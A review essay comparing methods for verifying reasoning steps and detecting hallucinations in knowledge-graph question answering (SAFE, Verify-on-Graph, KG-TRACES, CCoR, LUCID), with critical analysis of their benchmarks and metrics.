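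The hard cases raised average answer accuracy from 82.7% to 85.6%. The gain was largest on MuSiQue, at 4.2 points, and varied widely between the models the verifier checked. Llama-3.1-8B gained 6.1 points and Qwen2.5-14B only 0.4. Since accuracy without verification was about 77%, the corrupted steps alone produced roughly two thirds of the total gain. They still left the verifier with clear weaknesses, and 848 cases selected from the known ones are unlikely to have fixed them all. GRACE would offer a more direct test, because people labelled its natural errors and many of its questions come from the same datasets.

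The quality of the questions also mattered. When Kwon and colleagues added 5,300 training examples made from flagged questions, answer accuracy fell by about 4 points.

### Where the Norvik trace would stop

When SAFE answers a question, the model writes one step at a time. The verifier reads the question, the evidence, the earlier steps and the new step. If it finds an error, the model rewrites the step using the verifier's guidance, up to three times. If the step is correct, the guidance describes what to do next. A trace can have at most ten steps.

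SAFE's verifier reads passages, but suppose that it received the five Norvik Labs triples instead. If it followed its instructions exactly, the trace would develop like this:

| Step the model writes | Verdict | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Reyes founded the company | correct | find her birthplace |
| She was born in Finland | unsupported | state the birthplace that the triple gives |
| Reyes was born in Turku | correct | find the country that Turku is in |
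| Turku is in Finland | correct | combine the last two steps |
| Reyes was born in Finland | correct | give the answer |
| Finland | correct | |

The loop first stops at claim 2 because the model presented it as a single fact and no single triple expresses it, although the claim follows from the triples under the joining rule. The answer doesn't change, but the new trace shows both facts behind it. All four claims in the new trace are supported, compared with two of five in the original.

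If the model then tried to add that Reyes studied in Helsinki, the verifier would label the step as overthinking, because the answer was already available. It would give the same label to the claims that the headquarters is in Turku and that Berg advised Reyes. All three claims would disappear from the trace, but the verifier would never compare them with the triples, so its records would not distinguish the contradicted claims from the merely unsupported one.

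This depends on the verifier following its instructions. If it has learned that Turku is in Finland, it may accept claim 2 immediately. On a literal reading, it might also reject the joining step as overthinking, because the answer already follows from the two previous facts. The training traces end with logical steps like this, so the verifier has presumably learned to accept them.

The loop also depends on complete evidence. Kwon and colleagues always included the passages with the necessary facts, and they acknowledge that real retrieval may miss some. Without the triple (Turku, located_in, Finland), the verifier could keep rejecting the model's attempts, and rewording them would not help.

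### Better answers, and why

Kwon and colleagues tested SAFE on 3,000 questions that had passed their check, 1,000 from each dataset. Each question came with ten passages, some of them irrelevant. SAFE raised accuracy by an average of 8.8 points across five models when GPT-OSS-120B graded the answers. That model had also filtered the questions and generated the training data, so they repeated the grading with Llama-3.3-70B. The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama-3.3-70B graded correct.

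| Model writing the steps | No verification | Model checks itself | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.0 | 72.0 | 85.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 77.0 | 73.1 | 84.2 |
| Llama 8B | 63.8 | 56.2 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.4 | 74.6 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.0 | 72.2 | 84.8 |
| Average | 73.2 | 69.6 | 85.0 |

All five models did worse when they checked their own steps. One question was about the 1900 population of Arizona's second-largest city, Tucson, which the passages gave as 7,531. The model confused Tucson with Phoenix, accepted the mistake when checking its step, and wrote an instruction to find the population of Phoenix. After failing to find that figure in the passages, it wrote another instruction to use external sources and answered 10,611.

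Kwon and colleagues address such shared errors by training a separate verifier, a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3 8B. Qwen3 8B's accuracy fell by 1.8 points when it checked itself and rose by 9.0 points when the trained copy checked it. A verifier can therefore help even if it comes from the same model family, though the copy may still share some of the original's factual errors. It may also miss errors that GPT-OSS-120B misses, because that model wrote its training examples.

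Much of the gain may come from guidance rather than from catching errors. Even after a correct step, the verifier gives the model instructions for the next one, which it learned to do from traces that followed a ready-made plan. The five models' scores range from 64% to 77% without SAFE but only from 84% to 86% with it, as one would expect if the verifier did much of the planning. In another example, a model had to say which of two films had the director who died earlier. When the model checked its own work, it compared the right dates but answered with the director's name. Feedback from SAFE's verifier led it to connect each director to a film first and later specified that the answer should be a film title. Testing a verifier that could only accept or reject steps would show how much of the improvement comes from detecting errors.

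Better answers also don't prove that the remaining steps are supported. An early version of the paper described the resulting traces as guaranteed to be verifiable, but an 8-billion-parameter model decides which steps to accept. GRACE fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for a similar job, and it had an F1 of only 77.3 on multi-hop questions. The test traces were unusually difficult, but the score suggests that a verifier of this size will accept some bad steps and reject some good ones. Even an accurate verifier can't force the model to correct a mistake, and Kwon and colleagues saw models ignore good guidance and repeat the same mistake.

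SAFE averages fewer than 15 model calls per question. Self-checking needed nearly 60 at the highest retry limits, because models kept revising the same faulty reasoning. Each call includes the passages again, so the model and verifier together process about 48,000 tokens per question. Storing the results for text they have already processed cuts the number of tokens they need to process by 89%, to about 5,300.

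### Verify-on-Graph

SAFE's verifier reads text, even though its rules refer to triples, whereas Verify-on-Graph retrieves real triples as it reasons. Zhao and colleagues report that Verify-on-Graph improves both accuracy and efficiency on three sets of questions. The method description and figures used here come from Papernotes' *VoG*, an unofficial summary that may contain mistakes.

The system divides the work among three language-model agents. The first writes a plan in which every step includes an action and a prediction of what the graph will return. The second carries out the action by choosing relevant relations and then fetching the entities they lead to. The third compares the retrieved triples with the prediction, helped by an entailment model, DeBERTa. If they agree, the system moves on; otherwise, the first agent rewrites the rest of the plan.

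For Norvik Labs, the plan might be to find the founder and then that person's country of birth. The first search returns Ana Reyes, as expected. The second returns Turku, a city rather than a country, so the check fails and the planner adds a search for Turku's country. Verify-on-Graph would therefore stop at the same point as SAFE, but SAFE checks whether a claim is supported, while Verify-on-Graph checks whether the search found what the plan predicted. The claims about Reyes's studies, the company's headquarters and Berg would probably never arise, because the plan doesn't require them. However, a check on search results can't detect an unsupported claim that the model adds when it writes its answer.

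When revising a plan, the system must decide how much information to show the planner. It can supply only the latest triples, add the relations available at the next link, or include the whole plan and everything found so far. It treats this choice as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which one repeatedly picks among options and learns from the results which ones pay off. The reward for each choice is:

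reward = (1 − λ) × quality + λ × agreement, where λ = β·e^(−H)

Quality measures how well the revised plan fits the evidence, agreement measures how far several candidate plans agree with one another, β is a constant, and H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. According to Papernotes, high uncertainty gives more weight to agreement. But in the formula, λ shrinks as H grows, which gives agreement less weight, so either the formula or the explanation is wrong.

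The three question sets are CWQ, WebQSP and WebQuestions. WebQSP takes its questions from WebQuestions, which is older. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers. PoG is an earlier system that can also correct its own search.

| System | Model | WebQSP | CWQ | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph | GPT-4 | 82.6 | 67.6 | 57.9 |
| PoG | GPT-4 | 87.3 | 75.0 | 71.7 |
| Verify-on-Graph | GPT-4 | 88.7 | 77.6 | 72.3 |
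| PoG | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.5 | 46.0 | 46.2 |
| Verify-on-Graph | Qwen2.5-7B | 67.3 | 53.3 | 52.8 |
| Verify-on-Graph | GPT-3.5 | 83.2 | 64.7 | 63.0 |
| Verify-on-Graph, latest triples only | GPT-3.5 | 80.6 | 60.1 | 58.2 |
| Verify-on-Graph, no verification or revision | GPT-3.5 | 72.1 | 51.7 | 55.8 |

With GPT-4, the gain over PoG is at most 2.6 points, while the smaller Qwen model gains between 6.6 and 8.8 points. Removing verification and revision lowers GPT-3.5's score on CWQ by 13.0 points, by far the largest effect in the table's last three rows. But because this removes both parts at once, it shows the value of being able to change a plan after a failed check and is little evidence of how accurate the checks are. A system that revised its plan at random moments, or after every step, would be a useful comparison.

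Papernotes reports token use rather than the number of model calls. On WebQSP, Verify-on-Graph used 57% as many tokens as Think-on-Graph, probably because a plan rules out many searches in advance. As described, the loop needs one call for the plan and at least two for each link, plus any calls for revisions.

Freebase's unnamed intermediate nodes are still a problem. If a search for the head of Norvik Labs returns only an identifier for an appointment, the verifier can detect that the result isn't the expected person, but the identifier provides little information for planning the next step.

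## Recording where each step came from: KG-TRACES and Chain-of-Relations

SAFE and Verify-on-Graph make extra model calls to check steps. Recording where each step came from takes less computation and lets a reader see which steps came from the graph and which from the model's memory. *KG-TRACES* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to tag its own steps as taken from the graph or inferred. A later system, Compositional Chain-of-Relations, instead uses a program to log whether graph queries or the model's memory produced the answer.

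### Training a model to tag its sources

KG-TRACES is a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on WebQSP and CWQ. Given a question, it first predicts sequences of relations that might lead to the answer, such as "founded by, born in, located in". A program follows these sequences through Freebase and returns the paths it finds. The model then writes its reasoning, tagging what comes from the graph as KG and what it adds as INFERRED. For 11.5% of WebQSP test questions and 32.7% of CWQ test questions, the program could not follow any of the model's top three sequences, so it returned no paths.

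A larger model, Qwen-72B, wrote the tagged reasoning for the training set. Its prompt contained the question, the correct answer and a numbered list of triples. The model had to write a detailed reasoning process and label each path it used as KG or INFERRED, and as effective or ineffective. In the prompt's worked example, the question is which 2010 film Christopher Nolan directed and Leonardo DiCaprio starred in. The first step cites triple 1, which links DiCaprio to a film, and the second cites triple 2, which links that film to Nolan. Both steps carry the tags KG and effective.

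The tags in this example apply to triples, not sentences. Triple 1 did come from the graph, so its tag is correct regardless of what the sentence beside it says. A model that learned to tag this way could write "Berg advised Reyes", cite the triple (Ana Reyes, advised, Jon Berg), which states the reverse, and still correctly tag the triple as coming from the graph.

Qwen-72B also had the answer before it started writing, so its tags show how it sorted the evidence when explaining a known answer. The smaller model may rely on different evidence when it has to find the answer itself. Three other models scored 2,000 of the training traces for correctness and quality, but their prompt left out the retrieved paths, so they couldn't check whether a KG tag was right.

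The tags don't make the answers more accurate. With paths from the graph, KG-TRACES answered 87.1% of WebQSP questions and 65.6% of CWQ questions correctly, compared with 88.1% and 68.1% for a version without tags. The value of the tags therefore depends on whether a reader can trust them.

### An audit of 300 questions

Wu and colleagues tested this in a November 2026 revision. They sampled 150 test questions from each dataset and removed the tags from the model's reasoning. They then gave GPT6-Sol the question, the paths and the untagged reasoning, and had it judge whether the paths supported each claim.

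| Tag | Supported | Unsupported | Total | Support rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KG | 1,414 | 331 | 1,745 | 81.0% |
| INFERRED | 212 | 602 | 814 | 26.0% |
| Both | 1,626 | 933 | 2,559 | 63.5% |

"Unsupported" here includes contradicted claims, because the judge had only two verdicts.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the tags largely reflect the source of each claim. The tags also detect unsupported claims moderately well. Flagging every claim tagged INFERRED would catch 602 of the 933 unsupported claims, or 64.5%, and 26% of the flags would be wrong. That gives an F1 of 68.9, compared with 53.4 for flagging every claim. The other 331 unsupported claims, about one per question, carry the KG tag, and a reader is likely to trust them more than if they had no tag.

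The Norvik Labs trace suggests which unsupported claims would go undetected. The table assumes that the model tags each claim according to its interpretation of the triples.

| Claim | Verdict with the joining rule and constraints | Likely tag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reyes founded the company | supported | KG | correctly passed |
| She was born in Finland | supported | INFERRED | false alarm |
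| She studied in Helsinki | unsupported | INFERRED | caught |
| The company is based in Turku | contradicted | KG | missed |
| Berg advised Reyes | contradicted | KG | missed |

The training prompt defines INFERRED as knowledge without explicit support in the graph. This covers valid deductions from two triples as well as facts from memory, so some of the 212 supported claims with this tag may be tagged correctly. The last two claims are misreadings. A model that misreads a triple will tag the resulting claim as coming from the graph. GRACE found misreadings about as often as claims with no basis in the evidence, so they could account for many of the 331 missed claims, although the audit doesn't sort these by type of error.

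The sample probably makes the tags look better at catching errors than they are, because Wu and colleagues chose only outputs that contained both tags. If an output has only KG tags, none of its unsupported claims are flagged. Suppose that for each output in the audit there were another of the same length with only KG tags, and that 19% of its claims were unsupported, the same rate as among the KG-tagged claims in the audit. The share of unsupported claims caught would fall from 64.5% to about 42%. Outputs with only INFERRED tags would raise it again, and they may be common on CWQ, where retrieval often fails. The audit doesn't report how many outputs of either kind there were.

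It is also unclear how many of the tags the model worked out for itself. The test-time prompt for KG-TRACES says that paths marked KG are from the graph and "more reliable", and that paths marked INFERRED are the model's own predictions. If the paths in the audit had these labels, the model could have copied many of its tags from them. Copying is harmless when a step restates a path accurately, but it doesn't show that the model can recognize what it has added from memory. Repeating the audit without the labels would test whether the model can tag its steps correctly when it has no labels to copy.

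The audit's figures also depend on the judge's accuracy. Wu and colleagues don't report comparing GPT6-Sol's verdicts with human ones, and GRACE showed that even strong judges make many mistakes on hard cases. If the judge wrongly rejected 10% of supported claims and wrongly accepted 10% of unsupported ones, only about 196 KG-tagged claims would be unsupported, instead of 331, and the INFERRED tag would catch about 77% of unsupported claims. A few hundred human labels would be enough to measure the judge's actual error rates.

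### Support and use

Even a perfect score in this audit would show only that the paths support the KG-tagged claims, not that the model used those paths. A model that had already learned that Reyes was Finnish could write the same chain through Turku. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) names this problem. When memory and the supplied text agree, the output doesn't show which one the model used.

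One way to test whether a model used a piece of evidence is to remove it and ask again. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) did this with suggestions from a user. A model answered a question once with the suggestion in the prompt and four times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the first answer agreed with it and at most one of the other four did. If at least three of the four agreed with it anyway, they counted it as having no influence. Each model also had to end its answer with a line stating what it had relied on.

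Eleven frontier models did badly at this. Their balanced accuracies ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, where guessing scores 0.50. Nine of them acknowledged an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55%, but it also credited the suggestion in 23% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference.

Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned smaller models on the models' own answers, changing only the final line of each answer to match the result of the removal test. This raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86. The labels came from the model's own behaviour, whereas KG-TRACES learned its tags from another model's account of the evidence.

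The same test could work for triples. If the model still answers "Finland" after a program deletes the triple that places Turku there, it didn't need that triple. But four reruns for each of SubgraphRAG's hundred triples would require 400 extra answers. The test can also miss evidence the model used, because if two triples each suffice for an answer, deleting either one doesn't change it. And the test shows only what the answer depends on, whereas the tags describe individual steps.

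Models seem to carry some usable information about their sources. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, gave four models a one-sentence document and a factual question, then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Before asking about the source, they edited the cache, the stored internal state that a model uses to generate further text. Removing or replacing the document's part of the cache never changed the reply about the source. Replacing the part for the question and answer did change it, even though the words were identical. When the replacement came from a run with a different document, the reply matched that run in every case they tested.

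So the models' replies depended on something they had stored while answering, not just on rereading the document. The stored state may record that a relevant document was available rather than that the model used it, and Afendulev and colleagues don't resolve this. They also kept only runs in which the model had already given the expected answer and source, so the experiment doesn't measure how often such replies are right.

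### Constraints answered from memory

*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) presents CCoR, a system that uses formal queries to the graph wherever it can. A program records when the system has to rely on the model's memory instead, so the model isn't asked about its sources.

Liu and colleagues' main example is the question of which American directors have worked with winners of the Oscar for best actor. Candidate retrieval finds the directors who have worked with these actors, and constraint handling removes those who are not American. Liu and colleagues argue that systems such as Think-on-Graph do the retrieval partly in the graph but leave the constraint handling to the model's memory. The model may then keep Tom Hooper, who is British, because it wrongly recalls that he is American. Every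 triple on the path to Hooper can be correct, so checking the path would not find the mistake.

The graph in the example lists 97 winners of the award, and candidate retrieval that keeps three entities at each link discards 94 of them, along with any director who worked only with those actors. Some winners also appear only as identifiers without a name, so the model has no basis for judging them.

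CCoR therefore chooses among relations without listing the entities in between. At each link, a program fetches all the relations that could extend the chain, and the model keeps the three most promising. It then judges whether the chain makes sense so far and whether it has reached the kind of thing the question asks for. If the chain has gone wrong, the search returns to an earlier branch. In the example, the chain runs from the award to its winners, then to the directors they worked with.

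The first chain does not cover the word "American", so CCoR builds a second one. The model rewrites the remaining condition as a question, "Among all directors, who is from America?", and applies it to the directors rather than the actors. It then searches for a relation that leads from a director to a nationality. The program combines the two chains into one query, which keeps only the directors whom the graph lists as American.

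If CCoR can't build the first chain, the model answers the whole question from memory. If CCoR finds candidates but can't build the second chain, it asks the model to filter the candidates from memory.

### The Knowledge-Grounded Rate and Faithful-F1

Liu and colleagues turn this record into a score by giving each answer a weight.

| Source of the answer | Weight | In the Oscar example |
|---|---|---|
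| Graph queries alone | 1 | Queries find the directors and check their nationality |
| Graph queries and memory | 0.5 | A query finds the directors, and the model recalls who is American |
| Memory alone | 0 | The model names directors it remembers |

The Knowledge-Grounded Rate (KGR) is the average weight over all N questions:

KGR = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) / N

Faithful-F1 multiplies this by the average F1 of the answers:

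Faithful-F1 = KGR × F1

The next table gives the results with GPT-4.1-mini as the model. Plan-on-Graph is the self-correcting system called PoG in the comparison with Verify-on-Graph.

| System | WebQSP F1 | WebQSP KGR | WebQSP Faithful-F1 | CWQ F1 | CWQ KGR | CWQ Faithful-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 47.7 | 0 | 0 | 32.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Think-on-Graph | 57.5 | 56.5 | 32.5 | 41.2 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
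| Plan-on-Graph | 64.0 | 63.3 | 40.5 | 42.2 | 37.1 | 15.7 |
| CCoR | 78.0 | 90.4 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 69.1 | 39.9 |

A model answering from memory alone gets an F1 of 47.7 on WebQSP, about three quarters of Plan-on-Graph's 64.0. A high F1 is therefore weak evidence that a system relies on the graph. On CWQ, CCoR has a grounded rate of 69.1 and an F1 of 57.8, compared with 37.1 and 42.2 for Plan-on-Graph. It also makes about half as many model calls, 10.2 per question instead of 19.8.

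In one CWQ question, a system has to name the team Nate Robinson played for whose fight song is "Bow Down to Washington". CCoR's first chain returned eight teams, and its second checked their fight songs and left only Washington Huskies football, the expected answer. Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph both fell back on memory and answered "University of Washington", which names the university instead of the team and scored zero.

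When Liu and colleagues removed the second chain and let the model filter candidates from memory, CCoR's grounded rate on CWQ fell from 69.1 to 49.8. Much of that drop follows from how the rate is defined. Of CWQ's 3,520 questions, 2,266 have constraints, and a system that always handles constraints from memory gets at most half credit on those questions, which caps its rate at 67.8. The fall in F1 from 57.8 to 52.0 is better evidence that checking constraints in the graph helps, because F1 does not depend on the weights.

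The comparison with the older systems is less certain than the one between versions of CCoR. CCoR's weights come directly from its log. In Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph, a model reads the retrieved paths and then writes the answer, so someone has to judge whether it added anything from memory. Liu and colleagues applied the same criteria to every system, but when an answer agrees with both the paths and the model's memory, the written output doesn't show where it came from.

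### Grounded answers that are wrong

A weight of 1 means only that a query returned the answer, not that the query matched the question. Suppose a system has to find the country where the founder of Norvik Labs was born, and the graph also places Oslo in Norway. A query that follows the company's headquarters to its country will run without trouble and return "Norway", which is wrong but still receives full weight.

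A wrong relation can also return the right answer. If CCoR filtered the directors by place of birth instead of nationality, it would still remove Hooper, and most of the remaining directors would be American. The language model selects the relation and judges whether a chain is logically correct, so CCoR depends on how well the model interprets the question, even when the model uses no facts from memory.

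On WebQSP, some fully grounded answers must be wrong or incomplete, at least by the official answer key. The grounded rate is 90.4, so at most 19.2% of answers can have a weight below 1. Even if all of those scored zero, they would account for only 19.2 of the 22 points by which CCoR's F1 falls short of 100. If they scored 47.7, the same as the model alone, they would account for about 10. The rest of the shortfall comes from answers with full weight, though errors in the answer key probably explain part of it.

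A stronger model can also raise the grounded rate without improving the answers much. On 500 CWQ questions with constraints, replacing GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-5.4-mini raised CCoR's grounded rate from 61.9 to 77.3, but its F1 rose only from 62.3 to 65.1. The averages don't show whether this is because the weaker model had already answered many questions correctly from memory or because some of the newly completed queries followed the wrong relations, though either may explain it.

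Missing triples cause another kind of error. The combined query follows the closed-world reading and keeps a director only if the graph contains a triple with the required nationality, so it leaves out an American director who lacks one. A model that filtered from memory might have kept the director, but that answer would receive half the weight.

The half weight is a rough convention, because it can give two very different systems the same grounded rate of 50. One system always finds its candidates in the graph and filters them using memory, so every answer could contain a mistake like the one about Hooper. The other answers half its questions entirely from the graph and half entirely from memory, so half its answers don't rely on memory, and a reader can use the log to identify them.

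### Multiplying two averages

Faithful-F1 is meant to reward answers that are both grounded and right, but it multiplies two averages, and these don't show whether the grounded answers are the right ones. Take two systems that each answer two questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | KGR | F1 | Faithful-F1 | Average of weight × F1 per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | from the graph, wrong | from memory, right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
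| System B | from the graph, right | from memory, wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

System A has no answer that is both grounded and correct, and System B has one out of two, yet both score 0.25. Multiplying the weight by the F1 for each question and then averaging, instead of multiplying the two averages, gives the systems different scores. The two methods agree only when grounding and correctness are uncorrelated across questions.

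The published averages still limit what the per-question score can be. In percentages, it can't be higher than either average or lower than their sum minus 100. On WebQSP, this places CCoR between 68.4 and 78.0 and Plan-on-Graph between 27.3 and 63.3, so CCoR is ahead however the right answers are distributed. On CWQ, the ranges are 26.9 to 57.8 for CCoR and 0 to 37.1 for Plan-on-Graph. These overlap, so CCoR is probably ahead there too, but that doesn't follow from the averages. CCoR already logs which fallback it used for each question, so Liu and colleagues could calculate its per-question score without rerunning the system.

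## Predicting hallucination from attention and graph structure: LUCID and KG-Guard

LUCID and KG-Guard learn from labelled examples which patterns tend to accompany bad answers, then estimate the probability that a new answer is bad. They don't test claims against the triples or record where the claims came from. This avoids the mistakes programs make when extracting claims or turning triples into sentences, but the methods give no reason for their estimates.

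### Attention to the path and drift from the triples

In *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of error inside a model while it answered questions about films. Answering each question required one triple, and the prompt contained 20.

When a language model produces a token, each of its attention heads spreads a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens. These weights indicate where the head gets its information. Researchers believe that other components, called feed-forward networks, hold much of the model's parametric knowledge. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) had already used both components to study errors about passages of text. In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads scored higher on average for using the passages when the response was truthful than when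 it was hallucinated. The later feed-forward networks contributed more in the hallucinated responses.

Li and colleagues defined two measures for triples:

- **Path reliance** is the attention that answer tokens pay to the shortest path between the question's entities and the correct answer, minus the attention they pay to everything else. The program averages it over all layers, heads and answer tokens.
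- **Alignment** compares the model's internal representation of each answer token with its representations of the triples on and around the path. The program keeps the highest cosine similarity for each token and averages these. A low value means that the representation has drifted away from the triples.

They expected high reliance and low alignment to accompany errors. In 5,000 answers by Llama-2-7B, hallucinated answers had alignment 0.60 standard deviations lower than the other answers, a moderate difference, and reliance only 0.18 standard deviations higher. The next table splits the answers at the median of each measure and gives the share of hallucinated answers in each group.

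| | Strong alignment | Weak alignment |
|---|---|---|
| High path reliance | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Low path reliance | 5.0% | 22.2% |

Among weakly aligned answers, those that relied less on the path were wrong twice as often, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that broad attention without alignment leaves the model with scattered signals. A simpler explanation is that the shortest path for a one-triple question is the triple containing the answer, so the model ought to attend to it. Average reliance also varied little across the four groups, from 0.70 to 0.75, which means 85% to 88% of the attention went to the path in every group.

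Li and colleagues then trained a classifier on these measures and some surface features of the answer, such as its length, repeated words and number of commas. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hallucinated answer above a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Features | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Path reliance | 0.55 | 0.51 |
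| Alignment | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Both measures | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Both measures and surface features | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The surface features account for about half of the improvement over guessing, and the researchers didn't test them alone. These features may help predict the label without revealing anything about how the model used the triples. The answers were lists of names, and a program labelled them by comparing their words with the answer key. A list of ten actors will match badly if the key contains only one, so counting commas would help predict the label. Even with every feature, the detector caught only 52% of the hallucinated answers from Llama-2-7B, and 44% of its flags were false alarms.

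The detector is also hard to use in practice, because the program needs the correct answer to find the shortest path, and anyone who had that answer wouldn't need a detector. The program could use the model's own answer instead, but a wrong answer would produce a different path, and the measures might behave differently. The results also don't show that the detector is better than checking claims. The entailment model in the comparison, for example, tested whether the answer contradicted the question and never saw the triples.

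### How LUCID works

LUCID, which Zhu and colleagues developed, does not need the correct path. It uses the whole retrieved graph and learns which patterns of attention matter, in three stages:

1. For each entity in the graph, a program averages the attention from the tokens of the model's final response to the tokens of the entity's name. It does so separately for every layer and head. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with 28 heads each, so 784 numbers describe each entity. The program does the same for each relation.
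2. It adds one more number for each relation, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the relation's name and the question. For a question about where someone was born, "born_in" should score higher than "advised".
3. A graph neural network, which passes information along the links of a graph, combines these numbers into one probability.

In each round, the network updates the vector of numbers for an entity using those of its neighbours:

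new vector = MLP(old vector + sum of ReLU(neighbour's vector + link's vector))

The sum runs over the entity's neighbours, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and MLP is a small trained neural network. After two rounds, the program adds up all the entity vectors and converts the total into the probability that the response contains a hallucination.

The network never receives the words of the triples or of the response, so it can't compare "Berg advised Reyes" with the reverse triple. It can detect such an error only if misreading a triple produces a recognizable pattern of attention, which the experiments don't test separately.

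### The annotated responses

Zhu and colleagues trained LUCID on responses to CWQ questions and tested it on GrailQA, WebQSP and QALD-10 (a smaller set of varied questions). The test responses came from three systems: Think-on-Graph; Readi, in which the model drafts a path and edits it if it isn't in the graph; and StructGPT, in which the model reads the graph through a few fixed functions. LUCID's training responses all came from Readi, so the responses from the other two test whether it works on systems it wasn't trained on.

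Two people labelled each response and a third settled disagreements. The researchers measured the annotators' agreement but don't report it. The average hallucination rate of 29.65% comes from these labels. In one example, the model had to name a business conference sponsored by a company called PLS Inc. The company sponsors both MarketMakers and Dealmakers Expo, but the retrieved triples classify only MarketMakers as a business conference. The model chose Dealmakers Expo because it "sounds like a business-focused event". A claim checker could plausibly use the triples to catch this error too.

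The labels don't distinguish conflicts with the triples from conflicts with the world, so they include errors like the outdated stadium name. LUCID has little chance of detecting these errors, because the model has used the triple correctly and its attention should look normal.

It is also unclear how the annotators treated true statements that the triples don't support. The formal definition of hallucination covers only statements that are inconsistent with the facts or the triples, but the labelling instructions also include statements that are "not supported by" the facts or the triples. If Ana Reyes did study in Helsinki, the claim that she did would not be a hallucination under the definition but might be one under the instructions.

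### LUCID compared with detectors that read the text

Zhu and colleagues compared LUCID with 15 other methods, including four designed for answers based on retrieved text. RAGAs splits a response into statements and reports the share that the context supports, much like a support rate. TruLens scores how well the context supports the response. LettuceDetect (Kovács and Recski, 2025) is a small classifier that marks each unsupported word. ReDeEP combines its two internal scores. The table gives the AUC of each, using the better of two versions of ReDeEP.

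| System and questions | LUCID | ReDeEP | TruLens | RAGAs | LettuceDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readi, GrailQA | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Readi, WebQSP | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Readi, QALD-10 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Think-on-Graph, GrailQA | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Think-on-Graph, WebQSP | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Think-on-Graph, QALD-10 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
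| StructGPT, GrailQA | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| StructGPT, WebQSP | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| StructGPT, QALD-10 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

LUCID had the highest AUC in six of the nine settings. TruLens beat it on Readi's answers to GrailQA. On StructGPT's answers, a prompted language model did slightly better than LUCID on WebQSP, and SelfCheckGPT did slightly better on QALD-10. SelfCheckGPT samples several of the model's answers to the same question and treats disagreement between them as a sign of error.

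LUCID leads in all nine settings on the paper's main score, which averages accuracy, AUC and the correlation between a detector's scores and the labels. This average is hard to interpret, because guessing gives 0.5 on AUC and 0 on correlation. Accuracy is not very informative either. LUCID averages 72.6%, while a detector that passed every response would be right about 70% of the time at the average hallucination rate. Low accuracy doesn't make LUCID useless, because its threshold is meant to balance missed errors against false alarms, but AUC is the better guide.

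By that measure, LUCID's lead over ReDeEP is small, averaging 0.03, or under 0.02 without StructGPT's answers to WebQSP. ReDeEP treats the triples as ordinary text, so most of the useful information seems to be in the model's internal signals, with the graph adding a little more. Zhu and colleagues' tests are consistent with this. Replacing the attention scores with random numbers hurt LUCID much more than removing the similarity between relations and the question. Replacing the graph network with one that ignores links also made it worse.

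On RAGTruth, a set of responses about web passages, news articles and business data, Kovács and Recski report an F1 of 79.2 for LettuceDetect, 60.4 for TruLens and 52.0 for RAGAs. But in Zhu and colleagues' tests, LettuceDetect had the lowest AUC of the three. This may be because it was trained on RAGTruth's training examples and lists of triples are too unfamiliar. In support of this explanation, Kumar and colleagues found that adding triples made LettuceDetect much less accurate on company filings.

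But unfamiliar input should push a detector's AUC towards 0.5, the level of guessing, and LettuceDetect's AUC is below 0.5 in seven of the nine settings. Its scores also correlate positively with the labels in all nine. On Think-on-Graph's answers to QALD-10, its correlation is 0.41, almost as high as LUCID's 0.43, but its AUC is only 0.40. A correlation that high normally comes with an AUC well above 0.5. The low AUC may therefore come from how the researchers turned LettuceDetect's word-by-word output into a single score.

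The judges in this comparison were also weak. Methods that needed a language model used Qwen2.5-7B or GPT-4o-mini, and GRACE found large differences between small judges and the best ones. A claim checker with a stronger model might well outperform LUCID.

### Sending doubtful questions to a larger model

The best evidence that LUCID's probabilities are useful comes from an experiment on cost. Qwen2.5-7B answered every question, and the much larger Qwen3-235B then answered those for which LUCID gave a high probability of hallucination. With Readi on GrailQA, the small model alone got 69.2% of answers exactly right and the large one 77.0%. The combination got 76.3% right and cost $11.00, compared with $31.13 for the large model alone.

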